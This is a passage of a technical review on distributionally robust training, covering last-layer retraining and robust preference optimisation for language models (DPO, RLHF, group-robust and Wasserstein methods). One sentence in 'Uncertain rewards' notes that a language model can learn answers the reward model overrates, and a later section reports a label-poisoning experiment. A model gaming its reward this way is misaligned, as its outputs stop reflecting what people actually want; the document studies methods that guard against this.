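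4. Fit a new last layer to that sample, usually with some regularisation.

Ordinary training may already have produced useful features but combined them in a way that suits the majority. A simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates this with two features, one reflecting a background attribute and the other reflecting the label. In training, the attribute matches the label 90% of the time, so the first feature is a strong predictor. In the test population, the attribute matches the label only half the time, so the first feature no longer helps predict it.

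Under the simulation's formulas, the best classifier for the training population correctly classifies about 97% of each majority group and 35% of each minority group, an average of 66%. TabPFN's average was also about 66%, so it had learned the training population almost as well as possible. A classifier fitted to a large balanced sample would ignore the first feature and correctly classify about 80% of every group. With only two features, the new last layer would have three numbers to learn.

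The balanced classifier scores 80% on the source instead of 91%, but it becomes the better choice once the majority groups make up less than about 72% of the population. Unlike a calibrated radius, it doesn't depend on an estimate of how far the group shares will move.

Some results from the 2026 study support balancing, although they don't test last-layer retraining. One baseline gives a pretrained model labelled examples balanced across groups, using true group records and no worst-case training. Across the five datasets, it had a worst-group accuracy of 72.0% and a mean accuracy of 80.1%. Without balancing, the same model's worst-group accuracy was 47.5%. Group DRO with true groups, which trained a network from scratch, had a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% and a mean accuracy of 76.5%.

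Updating more of the model didn't help either. With Group DRO on the clusters, updating all of TabPFN gave a worst-group accuracy of 69.0%, updating its output stage alone gave 71.9%, and updating the 8,320 parameters gave 72.6%. With ERM, all three stayed between 47% and 49%, so the weighting of groups in training made far more difference than the number of parameters updated.

A balanced sample can be hard to collect. In the two-group example, 40 random calibration labels include only about eight people from group B, so a balanced subset has about 16 people. Getting 20 from each group takes about 100 random labels, unless the developer can identify group members before labelling them. Last-layer retraining also can't recover information that the frozen features have lost.

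### Fitting one target

Defenders of DRO can reply that fine-tuning fits one target population and provides no worst-case certificate. The first point is serious. In the one-feature example, the developer might collect the labels during a promotion that changes the slope from 1 to −0.5, and the slope may change back when the promotion ends.

| Model | Slope used | Excess loss if the promotion continues | Excess loss if it ends |
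|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 1 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Wasserstein DRO, best radius for the calibration distribution | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Wasserstein DRO, radius 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Refitted on 32 labels | About −0.5 | 0.03 | 2.28 |

Refitting is best if the promotion continues and worst if it ends. DRO with a radius of 0.6 does equally well in both cases, but the calibration labels don't justify choosing that radius. Held-out selection would favour the second row, which is still a better hedge than refitting.

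The point about certificates is weaker, because worst-case risk can be computed for any fixed model and ambiguity set, however the model was trained. A developer can fine-tune a model and then compute its worst-case risk from source data held out from training. DRO's advantage is that it trains the model to have a low worst-case risk, which fine-tuning doesn't do.

A developer can also bound the fine-tuned model's loss on the calibration distribution directly, using labels held out from training. If 32 of the 64 labels are held out, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.22 to the observed loss at 95% confidence. With all 64, it would add about 0.15. Fine-tuning on the other 32 therefore loosens the bound unless it lowers the loss by more than the difference.

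Deciding between the two approaches requires a test on a third population that differs from the source more than the calibration population does. Zeng and colleagues didn't run one, since their test data always came from the state that supplied the labels. Taskesen and colleagues also tested on the target populations that supplied their labels. Kim and colleagues tested transfers between states but took no labels from the target.

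The survey data would allow such a test. A researcher could train on one state, take 64 labels from a second, and test on a third that lies further from the first. The same 64 labels could tune a DRO radius, fine-tune an ERM model or retrain its last layer, with all three methods starting from the same features.

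## Worst-case training of language models on human preferences

Developers usually finish training a language model by teaching it which answers people prefer. The model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, and an annotator picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares the language model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen earlier copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, using the margin

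$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and $1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y^+$. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the comparisons, so it is a form of ERM.

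According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preferences in deployment may differ from those in training because of differences between annotators, selection bias and change over time. The prompts can change too. An ambiguity set can therefore cover changes in the mix of annotator groups, in the prompts, or in the comparison data as a whole.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

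*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets three separate limits on the adversary. The first is on how much it can change group shares, and the second is on how far it can move a prompt's embedding, the numbers that represent the text inside the model. The third, $\rho$, is the largest fraction of labels it can flip for any pair of answers.

Flipping a label changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, which is a rise of exactly $m$. The worst-case loss over labels is therefore

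$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho\max(m, 0).$$

Increasing the margin on a pair always lowers the ordinary DPO loss. For $\rho$ between 0 and ½, the robust loss instead has a minimum at a margin of $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the model predicts the recorded preference with probability $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.05$, this margin is about 2.9.

When $\rho$ is ½ or more, the best margin is zero, so training leaves the relative probability of the two answers unchanged. Suppose 60% of deployment users prefer the answer that the annotators rejected. With an ambiguity set large enough to cover these users, the model learns nothing from that pair, whereas with labels from the users it would learn to favor the answer the annotators rejected.

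Jian and Yang tested the method on short emotional texts, with a reward model in place of human annotators. They clustered the data into six groups, then created four tests by equalising the group shares, replacing words with synonyms, changing the preferred emotion from mostly fear to mostly anger, or doing all three. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model ranked correctly, averaged over the four tests.

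| Model | DPO, all groups | TPO, all groups | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 82.6 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 87.6 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 84.0 | 89.2 | 81.6 | 86.3 |

The components didn't always help most with the shifts they were designed for. When the group shares changed, the group component alone raised the smallest model's worst-group accuracy from 76.2% to 76.8%, while the prompt component alone raised it to 80.4%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from general regularisation. The full method added about 15 minutes to a DPO run for a 1-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs, mostly because of the search for worst-case prompts.

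### Uncertain rewards

In RLHF, the language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) therefore puts the ambiguity set around the rewards. It also replaces the worst-case reward with the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the language model's reward and the best achievable reward, both measured under the same altered reward scores.

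Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and the adversary can change these scores by 2 in total. Standard DRO gives each answer a probability of 50%, because the adversary does the most damage by lowering the score of the more probable answer. Minimising worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring answer 75%, because avoiding it would also lose reward if the scores were right.

In the experiments, the regret method peaked at 1.43 on a held-out reward standing in for true quality. The algorithm it modifies peaked at 1.27, and PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, at 1.20. Standard DRO reached only 0.79, so protecting against the worst rewards worked less well than ignoring the uncertainty.

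Other 2026 methods define the ambiguity set over different objects. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses KL and chi-squared sets over spans of text. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the adversary change the ranking of several answers, and the worst ranking is the reverse of the model's own.

### Training for the worst-served group

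Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply Group DRO to preference data, minimising the highest average preference loss of any group. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by $e^{\eta N\ell/N_g}$, where $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons come from that group and $\eta$ is a step size.
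3. Rescale the group weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model, multiplying the step by the group's weight and by $N/N_g$.

Groups with persistently high losses gain weight, and the factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often.

They trained Gemma-2B, a small open language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The prompt named the country. The most popular answer counted as preferred, and a random alternative as rejected. They used a variant of DPO called IPO, which uses a squared loss to push the margin toward a fixed value. The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-served country, and the losses differed less between countries.

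The training and test data came from the same five countries, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work in other countries. In some two-group simulations, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but chose answers with lower true rewards. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They also expect little benefit from robust training when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

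Ramesh and colleagues propose mixing the average and worst-group losses, with a weight of $\chi$ on the latter, to limit the drop in average performance. This $\chi$ acts as a radius. In the two-group example, if the average uses the source shares, group B's share can rise to $0.1 + 0.9\chi$. Covering the calibration distribution takes $\chi = 0.11$, and covering the deployment distribution takes $\chi = 0.44$. Calibration labels could help set $\chi$, but Ramesh and colleagues leave tuning it to future work.

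### One set around all the comparisons

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) put a single Wasserstein or KL ball around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and labels, and minimise the worst-case DPO loss over that ball. This doesn't require group records. Finding the exact worst case is impractical for a large model, so they approximate it.

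The Wasserstein version uses the small-radius approximation, which is the average loss plus the radius $\rho$ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss with respect to the text's embedding. The theorem behind this version assumes that $\rho$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which suits sampling error but not a lasting shift. The implementation drops the square root to stabilise training across many processors. The stated justification is that this gives an upper bound, but that holds only when the average squared slope is at least 1. The final $\rho$ is therefore better understood as a regularisation weight than as a distance to a target population.

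The KL version uses the usual weights, proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, but fixes the temperature $\tau$, so the implied radius changes with the model's losses. In the two-group example, a temperature of 0.49 raises group B's weight from 10% to 20% for the first model but only to 12% for the second. So even a developer who measured the shift exactly couldn't convert it into a single correct temperature.

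Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that emphasised fear and tested it on preferences that moved toward anger. Both robust versions degraded less than DPO as the shift grew. They then trained LLaMA models on labels from a reward model and tested them on standard benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the KL version with $\tau = 0.01$ raised the instruction-following score from 62% to 75% and the hard mathematics score from 3% to 22%, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 44% to 36%.

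Benchmark scores are indirect evidence about a change in people's preferences, and the DPO baseline may have been weak. Jian and Yang trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO, using different prompts and settings, and it scored 75.4% on following instructions and 19.5% on hard mathematics. They also retested the Wasserstein version under their four shifts. Under all four, its average accuracy was higher than DPO's with Qwen2.5-0.5B but lower with LLaMA-3.2-1B.

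The Wasserstein version computes two gradients per step, and Xu and colleagues had too little computing power to test it on the 8-billion-parameter model. Their bounds on the error in the learned parameters also shrink more slowly for the robust methods, at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust methods and 4 times as many for DPO. A better proof might improve the robust rate.

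### How researchers have set the radius

None of these studies calibrates a radius on a few preferences collected from a new population.

| Study | How the researchers set the radius or weights | Labelled target preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and Yang | Grid search on validation data | None in the main tests |
| Wang and colleagues | From how far training has moved the model, measured by KL divergence | None |
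| Ramesh and colleagues | Group weights follow training losses | Same groups in training and test |
| Xu and colleagues | Several fixed values, with no stated selection rule | None |

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) removes the need to choose a separate radius when uncertainty about an answer's reward is Gaussian. If the reward has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the robust reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty that keeps an RLHF model near its starting point. The developer only has to choose $\beta$, but that choice need not reflect the size of a later shift.

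In their main tests, Jian and Yang selected settings by average accuracy on validation data with the same distribution as the training data. The largest group radius they searched was 0.2. Moving from the training shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% to equal shares requires a radius of 0.32, so none of their candidate sets covered that shift. TPO still performed better under equal shares, so good accuracy does not show that a set covers the shift. Jian and Yang call for more principled ways to choose the radii.

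Their experiment with poisoned labels comes closest to the proposal because it uses held-out labels from the deployment distribution to choose the radius. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, left the validation and test labels clean, and used the validation labels to choose a label radius of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. When the flips targeted the pairs with the largest reward differences, TPO beat the other methods at high poisoning rates. When the flips were random, a method designed for random label noise did best. The validation and test labels came from the same distribution, so the experiment provides no evidence about a further shift.

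### Distances between texts and disputed labels

Almost every long prompt is unique, so KL and chi-squared distances between text datasets are usually infinite unless the developer first groups the texts. The estimated shift then depends on the grouping. Wasserstein distances depend on the embedding, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar. For example, adding "not" to a prompt changes little of the text but can reverse which answer is better, and rewording the whole prompt may not change which answer is better.

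The effect of a radius also depends on prompt length, because Jian and Yang limit the total movement of all the token embeddings in a prompt. At a radius of 0.01, an adversary that spreads the movement evenly can move each token by about 0.07 in a four-token prompt, the length they used in the emotion tests, but only by about 0.007 in a 400-token prompt. A radius calibrated on short questions would therefore allow much smaller changes per token in long documents.

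Some comparisons also have no single correct label, because one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). As with labels from a single environment, 40 comparisons from one person reveal less about the population than one comparison from each of 40 people.

Collecting more labels can't resolve a real disagreement between groups. If two groups send the same prompt and want opposite answers, the worst-group DPO loss is lowest at a margin of zero, which satisfies neither group. Ramesh and colleagues avoided this conflict by naming the country in the prompt, so the model could give each country a different answer.
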